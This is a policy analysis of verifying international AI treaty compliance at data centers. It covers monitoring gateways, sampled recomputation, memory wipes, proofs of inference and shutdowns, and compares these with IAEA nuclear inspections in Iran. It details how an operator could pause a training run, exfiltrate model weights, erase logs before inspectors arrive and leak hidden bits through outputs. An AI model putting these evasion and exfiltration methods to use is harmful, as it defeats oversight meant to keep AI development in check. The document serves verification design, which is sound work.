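Cankaya's *System Overview*, a working draft published by MIRI's technical governance team, describes a complete verification system that includes the gateway. Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in the draft, so it is better read as a proposal to be tested than as a finished design.

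Monitoring would run continuously, and the host would record which job each stretch of traffic belonged to. During a check, the inspectors would choose hashes at random, and the host would feed the matching data into a small, isolated cluster inside its own data center, perhaps no more than three racks. The host, the inspecting side and a third party would each supply one set of machines. Each set would reassemble the data, compare it with the hashes, repeat the computation and test the result against the treaty's rules. The cluster would release a verdict only if all the sets agreed.

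Repeating the work takes fast chips, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya proposes using a very simple trusted computer to give the fast chips the inputs but withhold the answer the host declared. Without that answer, the chips can produce a match only by doing the calculation.

A check fails outright if the host can't produce data that matches a hash. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the host may have lied, or someone may have recorded the wrong software version. If the three sets of machines produce different results, one set is faulty or compromised. Cankaya admits that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether cheating or a random hardware error caused it. The two sides would need to agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches, or a violator could blame every failed check on a malfunction.

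#### How much a sample could establish

If 1,000 randomly chosen records all pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% are false. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed limit, would take roughly the same share of chip time at the site with 100,000 H100s over 90 days. Inspectors could therefore test for a run of that size, as long as every record covers a similar amount of chip time.

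Repeating that many segments of a training run would take weeks, as the calculation for Beam showed. A record of inference can be as small as one answer, which takes seconds to repeat. This advantage depends on fine-grained records already existing when the inspectors arrive, and on the host not exaggerating how long genuine work took.

Cankaya assumes that the host wants to keep any cheating secret, so it could lose more from a single exposure than it gained by cheating. This assumption fits a government that values the treaty, but it fits less well if the government expects to have a decisive model within weeks and no longer minds being caught.

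### Wiping memory

As a more physical safeguard, inspectors could overwrite everything in a machine's memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine still held a hidden checkpoint, it wouldn't have room for all the random data and would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes measurably longer.

Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of linked servers would take tens of minutes, and that wiping their built-in solid-state drives would take hours. But in an early test by Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on verification equipment, wiping a single rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Moving the drives out of the racks would remove much of that problem, but would require rebuilding part of the site.

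*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping memory every few minutes, so that new checkpoints are erased before anyone can copy them in full to the servers running inference. A 24-hour wipe is hundreds of times too slow. The paper also suggests repeating enough of the site's outputs to reduce the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01%. The leak of 0.1 bits per token is about 0.5% of the most a token can carry, so if the two percentages are comparable, current methods leak about 50 times too much.

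A wipe during a short-notice visit could destroy the evidence that inspectors came for. They would have to examine the machines first and wipe them afterwards to make sure a hall restarted with nothing left over from earlier work.

### FlashProve and cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof could check an answer without a trusted cluster. With it, the host could prove that a particular model produced the answer without revealing the weights or other private data used in the computation.

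In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs for large language models. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for users to check which model answered them, but adds that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

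The host first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Each proof then links one answer to that commitment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token:

| Measure | Result |
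|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof | About 17 seconds |
| Computation compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

This is a large improvement over zkLLM, an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights, or about 2.6 tokens per second, though on an older chip. But proving an answer takes 72 times as much computing as ordinary inference, so proving every answer from 100,000 H100s would take another 7.2 million H100s.

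Proving a sample is much more practical. At the reported speed, one H100 could prove 1,000 answers of 1,024 tokens in under three hours, and inspectors could check the proofs in about five. That would fit easily into a visit, but the host would need to have committed to its records in advance so that it couldn't choose which answers existed.

FlashProve links an answer to a model, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else. A site could train a banned model on a tenth of its chips and still prove which model produced every answer it sent to customers. Inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chip time.

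There are also doubts about the software. The team proved the method sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the published method, the Lean version and the working program match exactly. Somebody has to compare them by hand, and rival governments would want their own experts to do so.

### Whether to verify inference first

FlashProve doesn't cover training, and most of the other tools are also easier to apply to inference. Some researchers therefore want to focus on "inference-only verification", which aims to establish that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives this as an example of a claim that a data center might one day be able to prove. AI 2040, which includes a detailed verification plan, proposes starting with inference and adding verified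 training later.

The technical case for this order is strong. Cankaya expects that inspectors could monitor inference in groups of a few hundred accelerators, with fairly little traffic crossing the boundary of each group. To monitor training, they would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster links that carry gradients and checkpoints. A ban on all training at a site would also spare inspectors from measuring a run or establishing its purpose, because any training there would be a violation.

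In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) accepts that the approach is useful but warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into it. She writes that verifying training is probably harder but would let some training continue under agreed limits, whereas inference-only verification suits a coordinated pause.

Lui's warning matters because governments may not agree to a pause. If they allow training up to 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, companies will go on training at many sites, and tools that only recognize permitted inference would be of little use to inspectors there. Even under a general pause, governments might exempt sites for medical or safety research, and a violator would have good reason to choose one of them.

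Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, since a site that runs only inference could be generating attempts for a training run elsewhere. Allowing only an approved list of weights would make contributing to a run this way more difficult, because the site couldn't load the run's updated weights.

For short-notice visits, starting with inference still seems better. It could clear the many halls used only to serve customers and leave inspectors more time for the few used for training. But an agreement that permits large training runs would need some way to check them from its first day, even if that meant keeping inspectors at the training sites full time.

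### What a visit could use

| When inspectors could use it | Tool | What it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | Signed identity reports from the chips | Whether the chips are genuine and run known firmware |
| On arrival | The operator's telemetry and network counters | What the machines seem to be doing, if nobody has altered the data |
| Within days | Sensors and fast meters on power cables | Whether a large run is in progress |
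| Within days | Commercial taps on outside lines | How much data leaves from then on |
| Within days | Unplugged links between groups of chips | That one run can't use the whole site during the visit |
| After months or years of preparation | Attested software on every server | Which programs the servers loaded |
| After months or years of preparation | A gateway and a trusted cluster for checks | Whether declared work explains past traffic |
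| After months or years of preparation | Proofs tied to committed weights | Whether permitted models produced sampled answers |
| After months or years of preparation | Chips that store hashes of their weights, as Shavit proposed | Whether a chip took part in an undeclared run |

A data center that already uses trusted execution environments for its customers could attest to some of its software on the first day of an inspection. Commercial network taps are easy to buy, but they copy the traffic itself instead of a hash of it, so a host would probably want to keep the recordings under a joint seal.

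The tools that inspectors can use on arrival or install within days mainly provide evidence about the present. To check past work with equipment they trust, inspectors need the tools in the last four rows, which cover only the time since their installation. If a treaty took effect tomorrow, inspectors would have to rely on the operator's records for at least the first months.

### How soon the tools could be ready

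Published estimates of the time needed range from months to several years, partly because they refer to different stages of the work. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That would be enough to test the idea on one server, but not to protect a large site from a government. Cankaya lists deployment within weeks or months as a design requirement, not a forecast.

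*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that measures such as frequent memory wipes and repeated outputs might take around a year to set up. Its author guesses that developers would then need at least another year to invent training methods that got around them, unless AI systems greatly sped up the research. Harack and colleagues allowed five years of serious effort before states could verify rules on computations inside data centers.

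A year seems plausible for a first version at a few cooperative sites. The longer estimate is more believable for equipment that two hostile governments would both accept, because the hardware for the gateway hadn't been built, the first reported memory wipe was incomplete, and each side would want time to attack whatever the other proposed.

Choussat and Khoja don't think an agreement should wait for attested workloads or pre-installed monitoring, but they assume inspectors who would already be working inside the companies. A team on a short-notice visit would need this equipment more.

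### Switching the chips off

If the operator can't show what its machines are doing, inspectors can ask it to turn them off. This needs no new technology, and inspectors only have to confirm that the chips have no power.

A shutdown makes undeclared chips much easier to detect from power readings. While the site with 100,000 H100s is running, a 1% measurement error could mask the power draw of 1,000 undeclared chips. If everything else is off, the same chips would add about 1 MW to a load close to zero. Inspectors would also have to disconnect batteries and generators or meter them separately, and seal the switches so nobody could turn a hall back on unnoticed.

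Cutting the power clears a server's working memory, so inspectors should first record which programs are running and copy whatever the agreement lets them copy.

The main drawback of a shutdown is its cost. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, turning off 100,000 of them would cost about $4.8 million a day, and customers would lose their service. A host might accept that for a weekend, but probably not for months over an unproven suspicion. David (in Somerville) argues that if verification tools were closer to ready, a treaty would be less costly and therefore more likely, because data centers could turn back on sooner.

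The operator could restart one hall at a time, starting with those that serve customers. Before each restart, inspectors would count the chips, fit power meters and unplug any links that inference didn't need. Halls whose past work was still unexplained would stay off the longest. A shutdown would pause a prohibited run, but the checkpoints would still be in storage, and the operator might already have sent copies elsewhere.

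## How long it takes to pause a run, move the weights and erase the logs

Under the MIRI draft, a host can keep inspectors out for up to 24 hours after the agency calls an inspection. In that time, an operator could pause a training run, copy the model to another site and make most of its stored data unreadable. It could not remove all the machines from a large data center or change what outsiders have already recorded about the facility.

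### Pausing the run

Large training runs often stop and restart because hardware fails. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites that count and an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have a failure roughly every half hour. Developers therefore save checkpoints frequently, and an operator could use them to pause a run before an inspection.

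Large runs typically save a checkpoint every 30 minutes, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing AI clusters, studied the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on a cluster of 504 accelerators. During pre-training, the run saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, and each save took about 18 seconds. When training ended abnormally, the run lost just under an hour of work on average. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes saving every 250 steps in pre-training and every two steps in the main reinforcement learning run, so a crash of the training machines during the latter lost at most two steps of work.

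An operator that stops a run on purpose can save a checkpoint first and lose almost no progress. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes saving a 923-gigabyte checkpoint in about 70 seconds. When resumed from a checkpoint, the software reproduced the next step of the original run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open-source language models, describes one command that stops a run cleanly and another that relaunches it from the latest valid checkpoint.

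Restarting takes longer than stopping. *Leto* (2026) measured a recovery in 88 seconds, but on only 64 accelerators and with the checkpoints already in memory. Beam's software took a median of about 10 minutes to reach its first new step after a failure, and a typical restart lost about an hour, including the slow period afterwards. Solar Open's cluster spent a median of 31 minutes loading its checkpoint and data. These delays are short compared with the visit, and even the visit would set a violator's training back only a few days.

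Shorter notice would hardly help inspectors catch the run in progress, since even two hours is plenty of time to stop it. They have a better chance of showing that the operator paused it, because they know when the host received notice. Beam's engineers recorded every failure and restart in a shared logbook, with the time and the fix. If a job on 20,000 chips stopped 40 minutes after the notice and the logbook showed no fault, the operator would have to explain why. The site's power use might also drop at that moment, unless the operator gave the chips other work. But failures are so common that a stop would prove little if the logbook showed a plausible fault at the same time.

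### Moving the weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes 2 terabytes (TB). A full checkpoint takes about 14 TB, or 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of two running averages of past gradients. In practice, Solar Open's checkpoints took about 13 bytes per weight, and Beam's took 15 in pre-training and 29 in reinforcement learning.

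The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection:

| Speed of the outside connection | Weights only, 2 TB | Full checkpoint, 14 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 3 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 13 days |

Inspectors should worry most about the 2 TB weights file, because it is enough to run the model and nearly enough to continue training it. *K2-Horizon*'s developers threw away the optimizer's running averages halfway through pre-training their largest model and continued from the weights alone. They then took 1,000 of the run's 450,000 steps to return to the full step size.

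Transfers are often slower than the line's capacity allows, because other traffic shares the line and the receiving machines have to store the data as fast as it arrives. The developer of *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a small Tamil language model, needed 30 to 70 minutes to copy each 33-gigabyte checkpoint off a rented server. At that rate, 2 TB would take 30 to 71 hours. A large site could probably transfer data much faster. Solar Open's storage delivered an average of 151 gigabytes per second when the cluster reloaded a checkpoint, about 12 times what a 100-gigabit line can carry.

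Some AI companies limit outgoing data to protect their models from theft. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic listed controls on outgoing bandwidth among its protections for model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for a cap enforced by hardware and low enough that copying a model out would take impractically long. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have taken more than that, whatever method they used.

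To prevent 2 TB from leaving within 24 hours, a site would have to keep its total outgoing traffic below about 185 megabits per second, which may be less than a busy site needs to serve its customers. At the rate Scher and Thiergart estimate for Llama 3.1, 100,000 H100s would exchange about 530 megabits of text per second with users. If traffic were capped at that level, an operator could send out 2 TB in about eight hours by no longer answering customers, though the customers would notice. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text compresses much better than weights, so a site could compress its answers and lower the cap. If compression reduced the text traffic tenfold, sending out 2 TB would take about three and a half days.

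Companies designed these limits to stop thieves. An operator under inspection could raise its own limit, so the limit would help inspectors only if someone else had sealed the hardware. The limit also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a portable drive.

The weights may already be stored elsewhere when the notice arrives. *K2-Horizon*'s developers ran a scheduled job that copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage in case the cluster's storage failed. An operator with a similar backup would have nothing left to move, but another company would hold a copy of the evidence.

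### Erasing the data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American advice on wiping storage, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which describes three levels of erasure. "Clear" usually means overwriting the data, which protects against simple attempts to recover it. "Purge" makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but can leave the drive usable. "Destroy" makes the drive unusable as well.

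The quickest form of purging is cryptographic erase. Many drives encrypt everything they store, using a key held inside the drive. Wiping the key leaves the data in place, but nobody can read it without breaking the encryption. The July 2025 draft of the guidelines says this typically takes a fraction of a second. The time doesn't depend on the amount of data, because the drive wipes only the key. The final version, published that September, added guidance on wiping keys and on when an organization can rely on keys managed outside the drive (NIST, 2025).

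Overwriting takes longer but could still fit within a day. Solar Open's cluster was using 963 TB of storage at the end of Lablup's 55-day study. Overwriting all of it would take a little over an hour at the storage system's maximum write speed, or nearly seven hours at the average speed it reached while saving checkpoints. Overwriting is also less certain to erase everything, because old data may survive in spare memory cells on flash drives that ordinary commands can't reach.

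All these times assume that the operator knows where its data is. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume this too, and warn that an organization that hasn't identified where its information is will probably lose control of some of it. Cryptographic erase fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup, or if someone stored data on the drive before turning on the encryption. A customer that rents cloud storage usually can't access the physical drives.

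AI developers spread their records widely. Reflection sent Beam's most important training measurements to an outside tracking service and stored the full set in Google's cloud. Datadog, a monitoring company, received a continuous timeline of the run, labeled by machine and training step, and another outside service handled alerts. Five organizations shared the monitoring data from Solar Open's cluster. An operator would need help from several other firms to erase records like these within a day. A secret project would probably avoid outside services and build its own tools, which would take more work but leave fewer copies of its records.

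Deleting the checkpoints may not hide that they existed. Lablup detected 523 checkpoint saves from monitoring data alone, because each one caused a surge of writing to storage. During steady training, the chips' activity also dipped briefly at each save, about every two hours and 13 minutes. If the monitoring data survived, inspectors could use it to identify the regular pattern of saves in a long run, even without the checkpoints.

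Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote their guidelines for organizations that want to stop others from reading old data. A violator also has to stop inspectors from noticing that data is missing, which is much harder. A storage system full of unreadable data would look odd at a site whose job log showed no large jobs. Well-run companies keep records of what they wipe, and the guidelines include a sample certificate for this. Inspectors could ask for recent certificates and check whether the operator wiped far more than usual after receiving notice of the inspection.

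Destroying evidence therefore fits easily into 24 hours, while building a convincing false history probably doesn't, unless the operator prepared it earlier.

### What is still there a day later

NVIDIA's GB200 rack, which holds 72 accelerators, weighs about 1.36 metric tons. To move one, workers have to shut it down, disconnect its power, network and cooling lines, and roll it over floors and ramps strong enough to bear the load. A site with 100,000 of these accelerators has about 1,390 racks, weighing roughly 1,900 metric tons in total. To clear the site in 24 hours, crews would have to remove about one rack a minute.

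Moving the racks would also require a site with enough power and liquid cooling to run them. Reflection tested each new or repaired machine for at least two hours before using it.

A small cluster is much easier to remove. The 320 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days fit in 40 servers, which a crew could load onto a truck within hours. Inspectors would then depend on empty rack positions, delivery records and reports from anyone who was watching the gate.

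| What remains | Why an operator can't remove it in a day | What inspectors could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the racks and chips at a large site | There are too many, and they are heavy | The largest run the site could have done |
| Chillers and pipes | They are built into the site | How much computing the site can cool |
| Transformers | The largest can weigh more than 100 metric tons | How much power the site can take |
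| Utility records | Another company holds them | How much energy the site used, and when |
| Cloud invoices | The cloud provider has copies | How many machine-hours a customer bought |
| Staff memories | Nobody can erase them | What the machines were doing, and for whom |

An invoice can help inspectors estimate the most computation a run could have used. The pre-training of *Agaram 2.5B* cost about $4,765, which matches 149.3 hours on a server with eight H100s at $31.92 an hour. At 40% utilization, that server could have done at most about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic in that time, well below even the MIRI draft's threshold for prior approval.

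Most of the evidence in the table concerns the site's capacity and energy use. Only the staff could say directly what the chips had been computing. Reflection had two people on call at all times during Beam's training, with a handover meeting every 24 hours, so several people would have known whether a run was under way on any given day. If they all stayed silent and the operator had wiped its records, inspectors could still estimate how large a run the site could have supported, but probably couldn't establish whether one had taken place. That limitation is the monitoring view's best argument for collecting evidence before anyone suspects a violation.

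### Preserving the evidence

#### Outgoing links

An order to cut the outgoing links may come too late if it arrives with the inspection notice, because a 100-gigabit line can carry 2 TB in under three minutes. A permanent, sealed cap on outgoing traffic would avoid this problem. It would normally be high enough for the site's customers and would drop automatically when the agency called an inspection.

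*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also suggests requiring every outgoing message from servers that answer customers to match an incoming request. Under that rule, customers could keep their service during an inspection, and nobody inside the building could start a transfer through those servers without outside help. An accomplice outside could still request the data piece by piece, so the site would need the cap as well.

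#### Storage and keys

Sealing storage in place is usually more practical than copying it. Solar Open's cluster had only 504 accelerators, but copying the 963 TB there over a 100-gigabit line would take about 21 hours. The host could make the storage read-only when the notice arrives, and inspectors could physically seal the cabinets once they got in.

But a sealed drive is useless as evidence if the host can still wipe its key. An agreement could require operators to deposit a spare copy of each key with a neutral holder, who would have no access to the drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard treat spare keys as a reason not to trust cryptographic erase, because the data may still be recoverable, but inspectors would want that. The holder would need to check periodically that the deposited keys still worked, since an operator could change them.

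A complete ban on deleting data would soon disrupt legitimate work. Beam's main reinforcement learning run saved 14.5 TB every two steps. At that rate, the free space on Solar Open's cluster, about 1,290 TB, would have filled up in fewer than 90 saves. *K2-Horizon*'s developers deleted older checkpoints during the run and usually kept one every 5,000 steps. An agreement could allow a similar schedule in normal times and suspend all deletion from the notice until the end of the visit. If storage filled up during that period, the operator would have to pause the job or ask inspectors which files it could delete.

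#### Logs

Logs are small enough to copy in full. If 100,000 chips each reported ten numbers a minute, at 8 bytes per number, 90 days of readings would come to about 1 TB, which a 10-gigabit line could carry in under 15 minutes. Sending the logs continuously to a neutral holder would be safer, because only the last few minutes of readings would be at risk when the notice arrived. Sending hashes instead would reveal less about the operator's business, but if the operator then deleted the logs, the hashes would show only that some records had once existed.

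The shared monitoring at Solar Open's cluster suggests that such a feed is technically feasible. Lablup's partners included the model's developer, a telecom company, NVIDIA's Korean branch and the storage supplier. Together they traced a storage problem that appeared only when about 60 servers were running, and not in tests on two to four. But they all wanted the training to succeed, whereas rival governments would argue over what the feed should include.

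They would also have to agree on who holds the copy of the logs. A company in the host country would be a poor choice, since its government could order it to delete the copy. A treaty agency with storage in a third country would be harder to pressure, and it could keep the logs encrypted until the council approved an inspection.

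## How this compares with cleaning a nuclear site

An operator can make most of a data center's stored data unreadable within a day. Governments have spent months or years cleaning suspected nuclear sites, and IAEA inspectors have often found uranium there anyway. Proposals for inspecting data centers borrow heavily from arms control, but computing doesn't naturally produce the kind of evidence that nuclear inspectors can rely on.

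### Why uranium is hard to clean up

Machining, heating or chemically treating uranium releases fine uranium dust. The dust settles on walls, in cracks and in ventilation ducts, and clothes and tools carry it into other rooms. Inspectors rely on the principle, set out in the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*, that every nuclear process releases a little material, however well operators seal it.

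A little material is enough because the particles are so small. A grain of uranium oxide one micrometer across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram, so one milligram could form about 170 million of them. A crew that removed 99.99% of the grains would leave about 17,000. Those can wash away or end up under fresh soil, but they hardly decay, because uranium's main isotope has a half-life of 4.5 billion years.

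Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton squares 10 centimeters on a side. They send these swipes to an IAEA laboratory, which screens and codes them and passes them on to other laboratories around the world, a scientist told Spectroscopy (2025). The laboratories use two methods. Bulk analysis measures the average composition of everything on the swipe. Particle analysis picks out single grains and measures their isotopes, the forms of uranium that differ in mass. A beam of ions knocks atoms off the grain, and a magnet sorts them by mass. Even a one-micrometer grain holds about 13 billion uranium atoms, which is enough to measure.

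The isotopes can show what someone did with the uranium. In natural uranium, about 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A higher share means someone enriched it, and a noticeable amount of uranium-236 suggests it has been through a reactor. According to the IAEA, particle analysis can also indicate the production process and the particle's age. In Iraq after 1991, the IAEA found uranium so depleted that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it, a method no one was known to still use. Further inspections and analyses led Iraq to disclose its enrichment program.

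Laboratories can take up to 30 days to prepare and analyze a swipe, according to Labcompare's *Fast Uranium Isotope Detection at the Click of a Button*, although Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has developed a faster method. The laboratories are also short of capacity. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* reports that the number of samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year, while the number of laboratories hardly grew. An 84-hour visit would be over long before the first result came back. In a nuclear case the delay does little harm, because the particles on the swipe don't change in the meantime.

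A swipe reveals only what was on the exact spot the inspector wiped, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran. Some places are also much better to sample than others. A sampling specialist quoted in the Taipei Times (2005) wanted dusty samples from inside buildings and had little use for a kilogram of soil. A government that tears down the building therefore removes the best place to look.

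### What cleaning achieved in Iran and Syria

The IAEA's reports on Iran cover several sites that the government altered before inspectors could take samples.

| Site | Suspicion or request | Cleaning | Sampling | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | IAEA asked to take samples in March 2003 | Iran moved equipment out and renovated a building | August 2003 | Low and high enriched uranium |
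| Lavisan-Shian | IAEA asked for access in June 2004 | Iran razed the site in late 2003 and early 2004 | June 2004 | No nuclear material in soil or plants |
| Parchin | IAEA asked for access in February 2012 | Iran rebuilt walls, demolished structures and scraped the ground | September 2015 | Two particles, too few to show nuclear work |
| Turquzabad | IAEA received information in September 2018 | Iran removed containers and scraped the ground | February 2019 | Several kinds of processed uranium |
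| Varamin | IAEA sent questions in 2019 | Iran demolished most buildings in 2004 | August 2020 | Processed uranium |

Kalaye Electric was a workshop in Tehran where Iran tested centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iran at first told the IAEA that it had used no nuclear material in the tests. It refused to let inspectors take samples in March and again in July. When inspectors returned in August, they found the premises considerably modified, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory.

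By September 16, about five weeks after the sampling, the IAEA had results to discuss with Iran. In October, Iran acknowledged testing centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) connects the renovation to Iran's attempt to conceal this work. The renovation hindered the inspectors, who couldn't see the equipment in place or take samples while it was there.

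Lavisan-Shian, a former military research site in Tehran, is the clearest case of cleaning that worked. Inspectors got in within weeks of asking, but the buildings were already gone. The IAEA cautioned that the razing would have made nuclear material in the soil very difficult to detect. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker) reports that Iran also refused to let inspectors examine the rubble. Inspectors still found uranium particles on vacuum equipment that Iran had once kept at the site, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012).

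The IAEA concluded that people at Lavisan-Shian had drilled a disc of uranium metal and chemically processed the flakes at least twice. It stopped pursuing the matter in January 2022, partly because the site had been levelled, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By contrast, inspectors found uranium at Varamin 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the buildings. The scale of the work may explain part of the difference. The IAEA believes that Varamin was a pilot plant that milled and converted uranium ore between 1999 and 2003, and this work would have spread far more dust than drilling a disc.

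Iran had the most time at Parchin, a military complex where the IAEA suspected Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a large steel chamber. Forty-three months passed between the request for access and the sampling. Satellite images from that period showed large amounts of liquid running out of the main building, and workers shrouding it, replacing parts of its walls and roof, and demolishing five other structures. Inspectors did not find the chamber when they arrived.

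The IAEA judged in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) that this activity had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. But the samples didn't support Iran's account either. Iran had said the building stored chemicals used to make explosives, and the laboratories found no trace of explosives or their ingredients. The tests the IAEA suspected could have used other dense materials in place of uranium, so finding few uranium particles was weak evidence that no tests had taken place.

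Turquzabad was a storage yard in Tehran. FDD dates the start of the cleaning to the summer of 2018, before the IAEA received its information about the site. Inspectors arrived about five months after the IAEA received that information and still found uranium particles, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Further analysis identified particles of low enriched and slightly depleted uranium, which the IAEA first reported to Iran in September 2020. But the cleaning had removed the more important evidence. The IAEA believes some containers left the yard intact in 2018 and doesn't know where they went.

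The Syrian government cleared the site of a bombed building at Dair Alzour and put up a new one there. When IAEA inspectors took samples in June 2008, they found particles of chemically processed natural uranium.

These cases show that uranium can survive renovation and demolition, and that cleaning sometimes works. They can't provide a success rate for cleaning, because the IAEA went to places it already had reason to suspect, and nobody can count the sites that a government cleaned or hid so well that no inspector ever asked to see them.

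### The two kinds of site side by side

The nuclear column below describes a workshop or small plant like those in Iran. A reactor would be much harder to move or clean.

| | Large data center | Nuclear workshop or small plant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop work | Minutes, with little progress lost | Probably hours or days |
| Time to remove the key material | Minutes to hours for the weights, on a fast line | Hours for a few kilograms of uranium; weeks or months for contaminated equipment |
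| What remains | Racks, cooling plant, outside records, staff memories | Particles in buildings and soil and on equipment, outside records, staff memories |
| How long it remains | Hardware until the operator replaces it; records until their holders delete them | At least 16 years for the particles at Varamin |
| What it shows | Mostly capacity and energy use | That nuclear material was there, and often how people had processed it |
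| How soon work can resume | Usually within about an hour, on the same machines | Months or longer after a thorough cleaning, unless another site is ready |

A violator can quickly remove the key material from either a data center or a nuclear site. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA linked the uranium used at Lavisan-Shian to about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal from a laboratory in Tehran. That much uranium would fill about half a liter, so one person could have carried it out. The IAEA can't tell whether Iran used it up, mixed it with declared material or still has it. Uranium in a sealed container may be as easy to hide as a hard drive, but it becomes harder to hide once someone works with it.

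Iran emptied Kalaye, Varamin and Turquzabad of most of what inspectors would have wanted to see, but dust stayed behind. Inspectors may learn from such dust that banned work took place at a nuclear site, even if they never find the machines. At a large data center, the racks would stay behind, but most of the evidence of what they had computed could be gone, so inspectors may find every machine without learning what it did.

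A data center operator also loses much less by cleaning than Iran did. Iran gave up the buildings at Lavisan-Shian and Varamin, and demolition on that scale is visible from space. An operator that wipes its storage keeps its buildings, chips and power supply. If it has a copy of the checkpoint elsewhere, it can resume the run once the inspectors leave.

A second site reduces this difference, because a government that had prepared one could recover from losing a workshop much faster than the table suggests. While Iran was refusing to allow samples at Kalaye, it was moving its centrifuge work to Natanz, a declared plant under construction since 2001, where it fed uranium gas into a centrifuge in June 2003.

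### How far the difference holds

Much of the cleaning in Iran took place while the IAEA was waiting for access. If inspectors had reached Parchin within a day of asking, they would have seen the building before workers rebuilt it. Quicker access would help less at a data center, because the operator can make encrypted records unreadable by wiping the key in under a second. The nuclear record therefore supports demanding faster visits, but it doesn't show that speed alone would preserve a computer's records.

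The gap may be smaller than it looks, because particles can prove less than they seem to. At Kalaye, the IAEA found uranium enriched to about 36% mainly in one room, and some particles reached about 70%. Iran said the contamination had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. By November 2004, the IAEA thought the samples tended, on balance, to support this explanation for much of the contamination. One sample with particles of about 54% came from equipment at Natanz that had not yet started operating, which also fits Iran's account. The particles were highly enriched, but much of the enrichment had probably happened in another country.

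Other explanations are harder to test. The IAEA had spent years asking Iran for a credible explanation of the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad. In 2025, Iran told the agency that its security authorities had found signs that sabotage or another malicious act had contaminated the sites. The IAEA did accept a possible explanation for depleted uranium at another site, which it calls "Marivan", but still held that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear-related work there.

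Inspectors also learn little about quantity from particles. At Turquzabad, the IAEA could conclude only that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. Quantity matters less under nuclear rules, because a state has to declare its nuclear material and an unexplained particle at an undeclared site is already a problem. Most of the proposed AI rules set a threshold in FLOP, so even if training left similar traces, inspectors who found them at a data center that was allowed to train small models would still have to work out how large the run had been.

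A careful violator can sometimes avoid leaving a trace. The IAEA had information that Iran used substitute materials in some of its early work on uranium processing to prevent contamination. Substitutes are good enough for practicing a chemical step, but a weapons program eventually has to handle the real material because a bomb's core can't be made without it.

Records held outside a data center and the memories of its staff can be more informative than a uranium particle. A meter reading comes with a date, and an engineer can explain what a job was for. But the host government may be able to pressure the people involved. IAEA officials told Solomon (2016) that Iran had not let them interview the top scientists believed to have overseen its weapons work. A government could refuse AI inspectors in the same way.

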